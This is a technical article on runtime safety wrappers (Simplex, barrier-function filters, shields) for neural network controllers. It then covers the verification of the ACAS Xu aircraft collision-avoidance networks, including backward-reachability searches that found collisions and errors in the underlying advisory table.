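# Safety wrappers and failure analysis for learned components in safety-critical systems

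## Learned components, constraints and safety wrappers

A learned component is a part of an engineered system whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error, rather than from hand-written rules. Most learned components today are neural networks. In aircraft, power grids, medical devices and cars, they take over work from lookup tables, numerical solvers, controllers and perception software, usually because they run faster, need less memory or perform better. A component's reference system is the table, solver, controller or physical process that engineers train it to imitate. Some components have no reference system, such as a network that learns to steer by trial and error using only a score to maximise.

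A system is safety-critical when its failure can kill people or destroy property. Its designers state constraints, which are conditions the system must always meet, such as a minimum separation between two aircraft or the power limit of a transmission line. An input or a course of events that breaks a constraint is a violation. Because a trained network may produce violations that nobody foresaw, engineers put a safety wrapper around it, a set of simpler mechanisms that check its output and correct or override it. The idea is older than neural networks and has many names. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial, lists emergency braking, sandboxing and conflict resolution among them.

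### What an average score leaves open

Developers usually report the quality of a learned component as an average over a set of test inputs, such as a mean error or a share of correct outputs. A constraint covers every input in the operating domain, the range of conditions in which the system has to work and for which its makers claim safety. A component with a small mean error can still violate a constraint by a wide margin. For example, a mean error of 0.05 m/s² in a braking command could come from a network that is always off by 0.05 m/s², or from one that is exact in 99 cases out of 100 and off by 5 m/s² in the other, which is about the full force of the brakes in the example below.

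A high success rate can still mean frequent errors. A controller that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so one that is right 99.99 per cent of the time still errs three or four times an hour. Hobbs and colleagues note that civil aviation requires strict evidence about any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. Testing alone cannot supply that evidence, because showing a rate that low with 95 per cent confidence takes about three billion hours without a failure.

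A further difficulty is that a controller's outputs change its later inputs. An open-loop test gives the component a list of inputs and compares its outputs with the correct ones, without running the system it controls. A closed-loop test runs the component with that system over many successive decisions. In this test, a small steering error can move a car closer to the kerb, into a situation the training data hardly covered, where the next error is larger. The next decision can also correct the first error.

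*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys learned models that predict the consequences of actions, and concludes that accurate prediction does not by itself establish safety. One reason is that a planner searches for the action with the best predicted outcome, so it tends to pick actions about which the model is too optimistic. The search therefore finds errors that a random test set would seldom reveal. In the paper's hypothetical example, a robot's model loses track of a hidden obstacle nearby and predicts a clear path, the planner chooses that path, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop. A chain like this, from a condition through the component's error to the safety violation, is called a failure mechanism.

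Engineers can sometimes prove that a small network satisfies the constraint. But most formal analysis methods have not scaled to practical networks with millions or billions of parameters, according to *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues). Testing can find a counterexample, a specific input or course of events that violates the constraint, but a search that finds none proves little about untested inputs. Engineers therefore limit the component's behavior from outside. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the learned controller's authority to the conditions that support its use, without trying to verify the controller itself.

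### The Simplex architecture

The best-known wrapper is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw's doctoral thesis (2008) summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose a programmer has proved a slow bubble sort correct, and also has a much faster program that nobody can verify. A small verified layer lets the fast program reorder the list but not add, delete or alter an item. When the program finishes, the layer runs through the list once to check the order. If the check fails, or a timer runs out before the program finishes, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever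 the fast program does, and would still be correct if a person did the sorting in its place.

Control is harder, because often nobody can tell from a steering command whether it is the right one. Sha's solution is to drop that question and ask whether the simple controller could still cope with the state to which the command leads. Three parts do the work. The untrusted controller, here the learned component, proposes actions. The fallback is a simpler controller or action that engineers can analyse fully. The monitor determines whether the learned component may keep control. At every decision the cycle runs as follows:

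1. Sensors measure the state of the system, and the learned component proposes an action.
2. The monitor calculates the state that the system would reach by the next decision if it carried out that action.
3. If the fallback could still keep every constraint from there, the action goes through unchanged.
4. If not, the fallback takes over. It holds control until the system meets a release condition, for example a wide enough margin.

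Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is complex and optimised for a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the envelope that the secondary controller can stabilise.

For the scheme to work, faults in the complex software must not corrupt the simple part, and the simple part must run on time. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed to meet both requirements. A neural network with 769 parameters balances a rotary inverted pendulum, a rod that stands upright on the end of a motor-driven arm. The network runs under Linux. The monitor and the fallback, a conventional linear controller, run on the same chip under a separate real-time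 operating system, and a hypervisor (a layer of software that divides the hardware) separates the two systems. Every 2 milliseconds the monitor checks the state of the pendulum and whether a new command has arrived, and it treats a late command as a fault. This check matters because, over 10,000 samples, the slowest round trip through the network took 3.976 milliseconds of the 4 available. In the run shown in the paper, someone pushes the pendulum hard and the network drives it towards a fall. The monitor then switches to the fallback, which steadies the pendulum and returns control to the network.

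### The recoverable set

Simplex depends on knowing from which states the fallback can still succeed. A system can meet its constraints now and still be in a state where the fallback would fail. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour. The car has broken no constraint because it hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

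The recoverable set is the set of states from which the fallback can keep every constraint from then on. Write C for the states that meet the constraints and φ(t; x) for the state that the system reaches after t seconds under the fallback, from a start in x. The recoverable set is then

R = { x : φ(t; x) is in C for all t ≥ 0 }.

Let F(x, u) be the state one decision period after action u in state x. The monitor may accept u only if F(x, u) lies in R. When wind, friction or other traffic can disturb the system, this must hold for every disturbance the designers consider possible. A monitor that checks only the state, and not the proposed command, has to assume the worst action the learned component is permitted to take. It may therefore leave the component in control only if the fallback could still keep the constraints after one more decision period under that action.

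Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checking only whether the next state satisfies the constraints would catch problems too late, because physical systems have inertia. Their safety proof, like most in this field, is by induction. The system starts in a recoverable state. At each step, either the monitor accepts an action that leads to another recoverable state, or the fallback acts and, by definition, keeps the system within the set of recoverable states. The proof does not depend on how the learned component works, so such a guarantee can still hold after the controller is replaced.

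The hard part is finding R. Designers can compute a region in advance and store it, as Nesti and colleagues did. They used a four-dimensional ellipsoid, covering two angles and two angular velocities, to approximate the states from which their linear fallback controller can recover the pendulum. The monitor then has to compute only one number, and a value below 1 means the fallback can recover. After a switch to the fallback, the network regains control only when the number falls below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching between the two controllers. For complicated systems, a stored region of this kind is hard to compute and often far smaller than the true one. The alternative is to simulate the fallback at every decision and check whether it reaches a state known to be safe, such as standstill. This handles a changing environment better, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer forecasts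 are more sensitive to noise.

Mehmood and colleagues extend the simulation so that the fallback need not be trusted and can even be a neural network. The fallback proposes a sequence of commands, beginning with the main controller's chosen command. The monitor checks the sequence and stores it if it would keep the system safe indefinitely. If a later proposal fails the check, or the check takes too long, the system carries out the stored sequence. The proof of safety therefore depends on the monitor and its model of the system rather than on the fallback.

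Nesti and colleagues' pendulum system departs from the condition because its monitor tests the present state instead of the predicted one. They write that a guarantee requires the one-step prediction, but that they left it out because computing time was limited, their ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable set, and no failure had occurred in extensive experiments. These are sensible engineering reasons, but safety then depends on a margin of unknown size.

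A wrapper can also be too cautious. A monitor that rejected every command would satisfy the safety proof, as Mehmood and colleagues note, but it would make the learned component useless. An intervention is unneeded if the learned component's action would have been safe, and a system's purpose determines how many unneeded interventions it can tolerate. Hobbs and colleagues contrast aircraft, where a needless manoeuvre interrupts the flight, with lift doors, which can reopen unnecessarily with little harm because people can take the stairs. They also advise against a wrapper wherever a simple controller would do the job, since the wrapper adds expense, parts that can fail and openings for an attacker.

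### Filters and shields

Simplex replaces the learned action completely or not at all. A safety filter instead changes the proposed action as little as possible. The usual tool is a control barrier function, a function h of the state x that is zero or positive exactly on the set of states in which the designers want to keep the system. The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from the boundary h is large, and the rule lets it fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all. It follows that h never drops below its starting value times e^(−γt), and so never below zero. Among all actions that satisfy the inequality the filter picks the one closest to the proposal. For many systems the inequality is linear in the action, so this choice is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that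 a small computer can solve many times a second. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the method with cars in view.

The hard part is choosing h. For a car approaching an obstacle, the gap alone does not work as h, because it shrinks at the speed of the car whatever the accelerator or brake is doing at that instant, so the inequality contains nothing the filter can adjust. A usable h has to include the braking distance. It must also leave the filter a possible action in every state, which is not guaranteed. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study how the quadratic program can have no solution when the safety condition requires more than the actuators can deliver. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a fallback for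 that case, which brings back part of the Simplex design.

A filter can also stop a working controller from doing its job. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) starts from a controller that always brings the system to its target and shows that, with the filter added, the system can come to rest in the wrong place or circle forever without violating any constraint.

A shield is a table of permitted actions that engineers compute from a finite model. They divide the states into cells and list, for each cell and action, every cell the action might lead to. They first remove the cells that break a constraint. Then they remove every action that might lead to a removed cell and every cell with no actions left, and repeat until there is nothing more to remove. At run time, the wrapper looks up the current cell and blocks any action not in the table. The term is not quite settled,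 and Hobbs and colleagues apply it to any wrapper that filters a system's actions during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

### A car and an obstacle

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s (72 km/h). It can brake at 5 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s², and its learned controller makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. The constraint is that the gap between the car and the obstacle never falls below zero. The fallback is full braking, which stops the car from a speed of v m/s in v²/10 metres.

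For the Simplex switch, the worst permitted action is full acceleration. In one period the car would travel 2.01 m and reach 20.2 m/s, and it would then need 40.8 m to stop, so the switch must act once the gap is below about 42.8 m. A monitor that also reads the command can wait until the gap is 42 m if the command is to hold speed, because the car would then travel 2 m and need 40 m to brake.

At a gap of 50 m, the switch still permits acceleration. If the controller keeps commanding it, the monitor allows it for three periods and blocks it in the fourth, at a gap of 43.9 m and a speed of 20.6 m/s. Full braking then stops the car about 1.5 m short of the obstacle.

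For the filter, let h be the gap minus v²/10, the road that would be left over after an emergency stop. With acceleration a (negative for braking), dh/dt = −v − va/5, and the rule becomes

a ≤ 5(γh/v − 1).

At a gap of 50 m, h is 10 m. With γ = 1 per second the limit is 5(10/20 − 1) = −2.5, so the filter already demands braking at 2.5 m/s² where the switch would allow full acceleration. At h = 0 the rule asks for exactly 5 m/s², never more than the brakes can give, so a permitted action always exists. The following limits apply at 20 m/s:

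| Gap | Switch | Filter, γ = 1 per second | Filter, γ = 3 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m | full acceleration allowed | full acceleration allowed | full acceleration allowed |
| 60 m | full acceleration allowed | no acceleration | full acceleration allowed |
| 50 m | full acceleration allowed | brake at 2.5 m/s² or more | full acceleration allowed |
| 45 m | full acceleration allowed | brake at 3.75 m/s² or more | brake at 1.25 m/s² or more |
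| 42 m | brake at 5 m/s² | brake at 4.5 m/s² or more | brake at 3.5 m/s² or more |

With a small γ, the filter corrects early and gently but often intervenes unnecessarily. Increasing γ makes it behave more like the switch. Hobbs and colleagues simulated a problem of the same form, also with ten decisions a second and a controller that always demands full thrust towards the obstacle. Their switch jumped from full thrust to the fallback, while their filter intervened gradually and stayed a little further from the boundary. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents adjustable intervention strength as the main practical advantage of barrier functions over filters that act only at the edge of a precomputed set.

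A shield for the same car must use the worst case in each cell, which is the shortest gap and the highest speed. Suppose one cell covers gaps from 43 to 44 m and speeds from 20 to 21 m/s. Accelerating for one period from 43 m and 21 m/s leaves 40.9 m of road, but the car then needs 44.9 m to stop. The table therefore forbids acceleration throughout the cell, even at 43.5 m and 20 m/s, where the switch would allow it. Smaller cells rule out fewer safe actions but make the table larger.

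### When the wrapper's model is wrong

All these numbers are calculated for brakes that deliver 5 m/s². If the road is wet and they deliver only 4 m/s², the monitor still calculates with 5 and permits one last period of acceleration at a gap of 42.8 m. The car then has 40.8 m of road but needs 51.0 m to stop, so it strikes the obstacle at roughly 9 m/s, even though every part of the wrapper worked as designed.

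The filter has the same error because its h uses the same braking distance, but it starts braking earlier, which offsets some of the error. From an initial gap of 50 m, the car overruns by about 3 m with the filter at γ = 1 and by 9 m with the switch. This benefit is largely accidental, and most of it disappears with a larger γ.

The guarantee is only as good as the wrapper's model. Hobbs and colleagues write that guarantees become invalid when the real system deviates significantly from the equations. Mehmood and colleagues assume an accurate model and consider the assumption acceptable because conventional control theory makes it too. Musau and colleagues, who put a Simplex wrapper around learned steering controllers on a one-tenth-scale racing car, fitted the parameters of their vehicle model to measurements, separately for the simulator and for the real car. This type of model tracks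 a car well only at low speeds, typically under 5 m/s. Above that, the proof would still hold for the model, but the model would no longer match the car well.

The standard remedy is to plan for a range of conditions instead of a single value. If the designers of the braking monitor allow for any deceleration between 4 and 5 m/s², the switch has to act at 53.0 m instead of 42.8 m, and on a dry road any intervention between those two distances is unnecessary. Nesti and colleagues tested their ellipsoid over a range of conditions by varying the simulated pendulum's parameters by 5 per cent and sampling states along the ellipsoid's boundary. The fallback did not fail from any of the sampled states. They add that such sampling gives no absolute guarantee. It also covers only the variations they thought to include.

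The measurements can be wrong even when the model is right. If the sensor reports a gap 10 m too long, the switch acts 10 m too late, much as with the weak brakes. If the learned controller uses the same sensor, the error that makes it accelerate also makes the monitor allow the acceleration. This is a common-cause failure, in which a single fault defeats both the component and its wrapper. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that plain duplication offers little protection here, because learned components often share design faults and fail together. It favours backups that use different algorithms or different kinds of sensor.

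### Fidelity and safety

For every system with a learned component, engineers therefore need to check separately whether the component matches its reference system and whether the whole system, with its wrapper, sensors and physical surroundings, is safe. Open-loop tests, or sometimes a proof about the network alone, can largely establish the component's fidelity to its reference system, but showing that the whole system is safe requires closed-loop evidence.

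How accurately a network reproduces a reference controller does not determine whether the system is safe. Suppose engineers computed a table of braking commands for brakes that decelerate the car at 5 m/s², and a network reproduces the table without error. On a wet road, where the car decelerates more slowly, it hits the obstacle, just as it would have with the table. A network that starts braking 20 m earlier than the table is a poor copy, but the car stops safely. Even a poor copy can be part of a safe system if it has a sound wrapper, though the wrapper will have to intervene often to correct its errors.

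Fidelity to a reference system supports a claim of safety when the largest error has a known limit and the margin by which the reference system keeps the constraint is also known. Suppose the reference system brakes at 5 m/s² and the network never falls short of that by more than 0.1 m/s². The car then needs at most 40.8 m to stop from 20 m/s, instead of 40.0 m. If the reference system always stops with at least a metre to spare, the car still stops in time. If 0.1 m/s² is only the average shortfall, the maximum stopping distance cannot be calculated this way.

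## Aircraft collision avoidance: testing a neural network against the table it replaces

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to ACAS X, a family of systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is developing to succeed TCAS, the equipment that large airliners must carry. Engineers calculate ACAS Xu's decisions in advance and store them in a table. The table takes up gigabytes, so researchers trained small neural networks to imitate it. These research networks were trained on an early prototype of the table and are not in service, but they have become one of the most popular test cases for neural network verification.

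### The table and the 45 networks

ACAS Xu advises one aircraft, the ownship, on how to avoid another, the intruder. Once a second, it takes in seven values: the distance to the intruder, the direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, the two aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It then issues one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" means the ownship need not turn. The other four are weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, where a weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

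To build the table, engineers describe an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. They assign a large penalty to a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically, and a small penalty to an alert. An algorithm then computes a score for each advisory in each state, equal to the expected total penalty, and in flight the system picks the advisory with the lowest score. Julian, Lopez and colleagues report in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the table has 120 million states with five scores each. The full version filled hundreds of gigabytes. Deleting states in regions where the scores change smoothly made it 180 times smaller, but it still needed over 2 GB, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware.

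In 2016 they proposed a single network with about 600,000 parameters, a thousandth of the number of scores in the table. The usual training method, which minimises the squared error of the scores, worked badly because in many states the two best advisories have almost the same score, so a tiny error changes the decision. The researchers therefore increased the penalty for any error that made the best advisory's score worse or another advisory's score better. In states where the table's best advisory was a turn, the network now gave the same advisory 90 to 94 per cent of the time, compared with 72 to 74 per cent under the usual method. Over the whole table, the network's best advisory differed from the table's in 2.07 per cent of states, or about 2.5 million.

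The network copied the table imperfectly but did better in more than 1.5 million simulated encounters, where the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.27 in 10,000 with the network and 1.55 in 10,000 with the table. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the network's output varying continuously and sometimes starting a turn a little earlier, whereas the table jumps from one grid point to the next. They also tried compressing the table by merging similar parts. One version changed the best advisory in 5.98 per cent of states but still had fewer collisions than the original table, because it alerted more often. Agreement with the table was therefore a poor guide to the collision rate even in the study that introduced the network.

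The researchers later split the network into 45 to speed up the calculation, with one network for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the remaining five variables as inputs and has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs, one score per advisory. Every hidden neuron is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. Each network has 13,305 parameters, and all 45 together have about 599,000, which fit into less than 3 MB.

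### Checking one decision at a time

Simulation tests a network only on the encounters that are simulated. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a program that can prove that a property of a ReLU network holds for every input in a range, or find a counterexample. One of the ten properties the paper tests, φ3, requires that the network never output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the ownship. The program looks in the range of inputs that describes this situation for one that gives "clear of conflict" the best score. If it proves that there is none, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

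The ReLUs make the networks hard to verify. If each neuron is fixed to output either its sum or zero, the network becomes a linear function, and standard linear programming can check the property. But 300 neurons allow 2^300 such patterns. Reluplex avoids checking most of them. It starts with a candidate solution in which some neurons break the ReLU rule, and repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off, only after repairing the same neuron five times. It proved φ3 for all 42 networks to which the property applied, in just under eight hours and with 52,080 splits altogether.

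Some properties failed. Property φ8 requires one network to output either "clear of conflict" or weak left when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was weak left. Reluplex found an input for which the network output neither, and its answer also differed from the table's. Katz and colleagues planned to retrain that network. They judged another property's failure on 35 networks acceptable, because the networks tend strongly to repeat the previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. This tendency contributes to one of the collisions below.

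Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. The ACAS Xu networks are still a benchmark in the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. The benchmark has 186 instances, each pairing a property with a network, and a tool now has 116 seconds per instance, whereas Reluplex spent 50 hours on one property of one network. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 benchmarks. Eleven teams submitted tools in 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates upper and lower limits on the outputs for a whole range of inputs. If the limits are too loose to decide whether a property holds, it divides the problem into smaller cases. Researchers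 also use the 45 networks to develop new kinds of open-loop test. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026), for example, calculates limits on the probability of a violation.

Rounding errors remain a weak point. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that its proofs are therefore not strictly guaranteed. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that fell outside the stated range by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another found a counterexample to it, and both results could be valid under the rules. Since 2026, a counterexample has to lie exactly within the range and be confirmed by a standard run of the network. Ladner and colleagues note that results very close to the boundary can still depend on the software that runs the network.

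Even a flawless proof of φ3 would give little assurance that the aircraft will not collide. The property requires a turn but does not specify its direction or duration, or require that it be enough to avoid a collision. A network that alternated between left and right turns every second would satisfy the property while the ownship flew almost straight on. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe such properties as sanity checks that do not guarantee safety over time. In a one-minute encounter, the system runs its networks 60 times, and each advisory changes the next input. Until 2026, the competition's standard language could not express a property that involves several runs of one network.

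### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the closed loop of networks and aircraft is safe. Their assumptions all favour the system: the sensors are perfect, the ownship follows each advisory immediately and exactly, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. A collision under these assumptions therefore cannot be caused by a late pilot response or a swerving intruder.

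Their method runs time backwards:

1. **Round the state to a grid.** An extra layer in front of the networks rounds positions to cells of 500 ft, speeds to 100 ft/s and headings to 1.5 degrees. All states in a cell now lead to the same advisory, so a single run of the network settles the whole cell.
2. **Start from the collisions.** A collision here is a horizontal distance below 500 ft with no vertical separation left. Bak and Tran divide all such states into 1,267,200 sets. These combine 4 cells of position, 11 ranges of ownship speed, 12 of intruder speed, 240 of heading, the five previous advisories and two cases for altitude, in which the aircraft either stay level with each other or lose their vertical separation over time.
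3. **Go back one second.** As long as the advisory stays the same, the motion follows linear equations. The state s′ after one second is e^A s, where s is the state before and the matrix A depends on the turn rate. The earlier states are therefore exactly e^(−A) s′.
4. **Ask the networks.** These earlier states lead to the collision only if the system really issues that advisory in them. The program runs the networks on every cell that the set touches, once for each advisory that could have come before, and discards the cells where the output is different.
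5. **Repeat.** The search along a branch ends when no states are left, or when it reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft (ten nautical miles) apart. At that distance the system is not yet active, so an encounter can begin there. If no branch gets that far, the rounded system is safe.
6. **Replay.** If a branch does reach a possible beginning, the program picks a starting point from it and simulates the encounter forwards with the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft collide again, it has found a real counterexample. Otherwise it makes the grid finer and starts again.

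The last step is necessary because rounding changes the advisories near cell borders, so a collision in the rounded system may not occur in the original. Earlier methods mostly worked forwards from a set of starting states and overestimated where the aircraft could be. If the estimate excludes a collision, the system is safe under the model, but if it includes one, the overestimate may be the only reason. Bak and Tran's backward step is exact for the rounded system, so on a fine enough grid its counterexamples usually still end in a collision when replayed in the original system.

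### Four encounters that end in collision

The attempt at a proof failed quickly. With the coarse grid, on a server with 128 virtual processors, the program usually needed less than a minute to find an encounter in which the original networks also let the aircraft collide. Bak and Tran print four encounters second by second:

| Encounter | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Advisories | Last distance |
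|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate turn | 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | right turns from the first second in range | 309 ft |
| Tail chase | 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | none at first, then right turns | 254 ft |
| Fast ownship, closing vertically | 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | none at first, then right turns | 499 ft |
| Slow intruder | 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | left turns, then a switch to strong right | 471 ft |

In the first encounter, the system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range and keeps turning the ownship until the aircraft meet 56 seconds later. An open-loop property that demands a turn would hold throughout. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range so that the turn can start earlier. Time was not the only problem, however, because a weak left turn begun at the same second would have kept the aircraft more than 2,500 ft apart under the same equations and starting values.

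They consider the tail chase particularly worrying. The intruder approaches from behind, and the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path. The system gives no orders for the first few seconds. When the intruder is about 54,500 ft away, the system orders a weak right turn, and over the next 54 seconds it turns the ownship almost 90 degrees, back into the intruder's path. The starting values imply that the aircraft would have passed about 4,250 ft apart if the ownship had flown straight on, so the system caused this collision. Overall collision rates can hide such cases, because a system that prevents many collisions and causes a few still lowers the rate.

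In the encounter with a slow intruder, the cause may be how the system represents angles. The direction to the intruder runs from −180 to 180 degrees, and both ends mean "directly behind". For 86 seconds the system advises weak left turns while the intruder's direction moves from −43 to −179 degrees. One second later the direction is 179 degrees. The intruder has shifted by little more than one degree, but the network's input has jumped by almost 360. The advisory changes at that same second from weak left to strong right, and 16 seconds later the aircraft are 471 ft apart.

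Bak and Tran call the jump a strong candidate for the root cause, but judging from their printed data, it was probably not the whole cause. The same angle also wraps in the other three encounters, and the advisory stays the same each time. In the slow-intruder encounter, the angle returns to −177 degrees after one second, yet the strong right turn continues. By then the previous advisory is strong right, so the system has switched to a different one of the 45 networks, and the networks' tendency to repeat the previous advisory may have kept the wrong turn going. A plausible explanation is that the jump in the input flipped one advisory and the dependence on past advisories preserved the error. Giving the networks the sine and cosine of the angle would remove the jump, but Bak and Tran did not test that or any other remedy, so the explanation is unconfirmed.

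The speeds help show how serious these cases are. Three of the intruders fly at about the speed of sound, which is rare in civil airspace but within the networks' intended operating range. The fourth flies at 390 ft/s, about 230 knots, which is an everyday speed for an aircraft. In the encounter with the fast ownship, the final distance of 498.5 ft is only just below the 500 ft limit.

### A proof for the rounded system

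Most of the collisions involved a slow ownship, which cannot easily get out of a fast intruder's way. Bak and Tran therefore tried to prove safety only for fast ownships. For speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, with grid cells half as large for position and speed, the program checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no path from a starting state to a collision. At 950 to 1,000 ft/s the proof failed again, and refining the grid led to the encounter at 964 ft/s in the table above.

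The proof holds only for the rounded system. The original networks receive the exact state, and their advisory may differ between the centre of a cell and other points inside it. An operator who wanted to rely on the proof would have to install the rounding layer in the aircraft, which would make decisions slightly coarser. The favourable assumptions that strengthen the counterexamples also limit the proof, which does not cover an intruder that turns, a noisy sensor or a late response. The proof checks the distance only once a second, although two aircraft at these speeds can approach each other by more than 2,000 ft in that time. Also, few unmanned aircraft fly at 1,000 ft/s.

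Julian and Kochenderfer had earlier obtained proofs for HorizontalCAS, an open-source system they modelled on early versions of ACAS Xu, with smaller networks and fixed speeds of 200 ft/s for the ownship and 185 ft/s for the intruder. Working forwards, they could allow for ranges of turn rates, pilot delay and sensor error, all of which Bak and Tran leave out. But a proof for two fixed speeds doesn't cover the fast intruders that cause most of the collisions in the full system. When Bak and Tran fixed the same two speeds for the larger ACAS Xu networks, the rounded system also passed, in about a minute, whereas the earlier analysis of HorizontalCAS took 227 hours of processor time.

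### What 1.5 million random encounters can miss

Bak and Tran also measured how well random simulation finds these failures. They drew starting states evenly from the whole operating domain, with the same favourable assumptions, and ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for each of the two altitude cases. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, batches averaged 17.07 collisions. When the vertical separation changed during the encounter, the average was 0.07, or 7 collisions in 150 million encounters. Collisions are much rarer in the second case because the aircraft have to meet horizontally just when they reach the same altitude.

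If collisions occur independently and a batch contains 0.07 of them on average, an engineer who ran one batch of 1.5 million encounters with changing vertical separation would have a probability of e^(−0.07), or about 93 per cent, of seeing none. The average is based on only seven collisions, so the true probability could reasonably be anywhere from about 87 to 97 per cent.

A clean result of this kind still supports only a limited claim. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in N runs is (1 − p)^N, or approximately e^(−pN), which falls to 5 per cent when pN is about 3. So after N runs without a failure, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that p is below roughly 3/N, a bound known as the rule of three. For 1.5 million clean runs, the bound is 2 in a million. This is why testing alone cannot demonstrate the failure rates that civil aviation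 requires.

The bound would have been correct here, since Bak and Tran measured a rate of about 0.05 in a million, some 40 times lower. But collisions do occur, and an engineer would need about 64 million runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The rule puts an upper limit on the failure rate but cannot show that failures never occur. It also applies only to encounters sampled in the same way as those in the test. Bak and Tran sampled all speeds and directions evenly, but real traffic is not spread evenly, so their rates are a poor guide to the risk per flight. Julian and colleagues drew their encounters from a model of real airspace and included sensor noise. This is better for estimating overall risk, but when two simulated aircraft collide, it is hard to tell whether the noise or the network caused the collision.

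Random runs also find only a narrow range of failures. The collisions at equal altitude mostly involved a slow ownship (133 ft/s on average) and a fast intruder (998 ft/s). (One sentence in the paper swaps the two, but its figures are clear.) The fastest ownship in these collisions flew at 452 ft/s, whereas the backward search found a collision at 882 ft/s. With changing vertical separation, the corresponding speeds were 343 and 964 ft/s. An engineer who looked only at the simulated collisions might wrongly conclude that ownships above 500 ft/s are safe.

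### Errors in the table itself

Bak and Tran tested the networks but not the table, so their encounters don't show whether a network departed from the table at a critical moment, as in the counterexample to φ8, or copied a bad entry. There is good evidence that tables of this type contain bad entries. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked with the ACAS X developers and analysed the table of ACAS Xa, the version for manned aircraft. ACAS Xa tells pilots to climb or descend, whereas ACAS Xu orders turns, but its designers produced its table by the same kind of optimisation.

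The analysis starts with a disc around the ownship that has a radius of 500 ft and extends 100 ft above and below it. If the pilot follows a given advisory, the disc sweeps through a region of space relative to the intruder, and the advisory is safe if the intruder is outside that region. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, derived formulas for the safe regions and proved them correct with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Each safe region resembles the recoverable set of a Simplex wrapper, with the advisory as the fallback. The formulas reduce the safety of an advisory to simple arithmetic, so the researchers could check all 648.6 billion grid points.

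They counted a point as a counterexample if the table's advisory was outside its safe region while another advisory would have been safe. About 15 billion points, or 2.3 per cent, were counterexamples when the pilot reacted after three seconds, and 2.4 per cent were when the pilot reacted immediately. In one case, the ownship is climbing at 3,000 ft/min towards an intruder 1,200 ft above it, which is descending at the same rate. Without an advisory, the two would pass through each other's altitude early enough to stay apart. The table's advisory is "do not climb", so the ownship levels off, and about 20 seconds later the aircraft meet. The developers traced the error mainly to an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would come close horizontally, and began improving that estimate. The case closely resembles the tail chase, although no neural network was involved.

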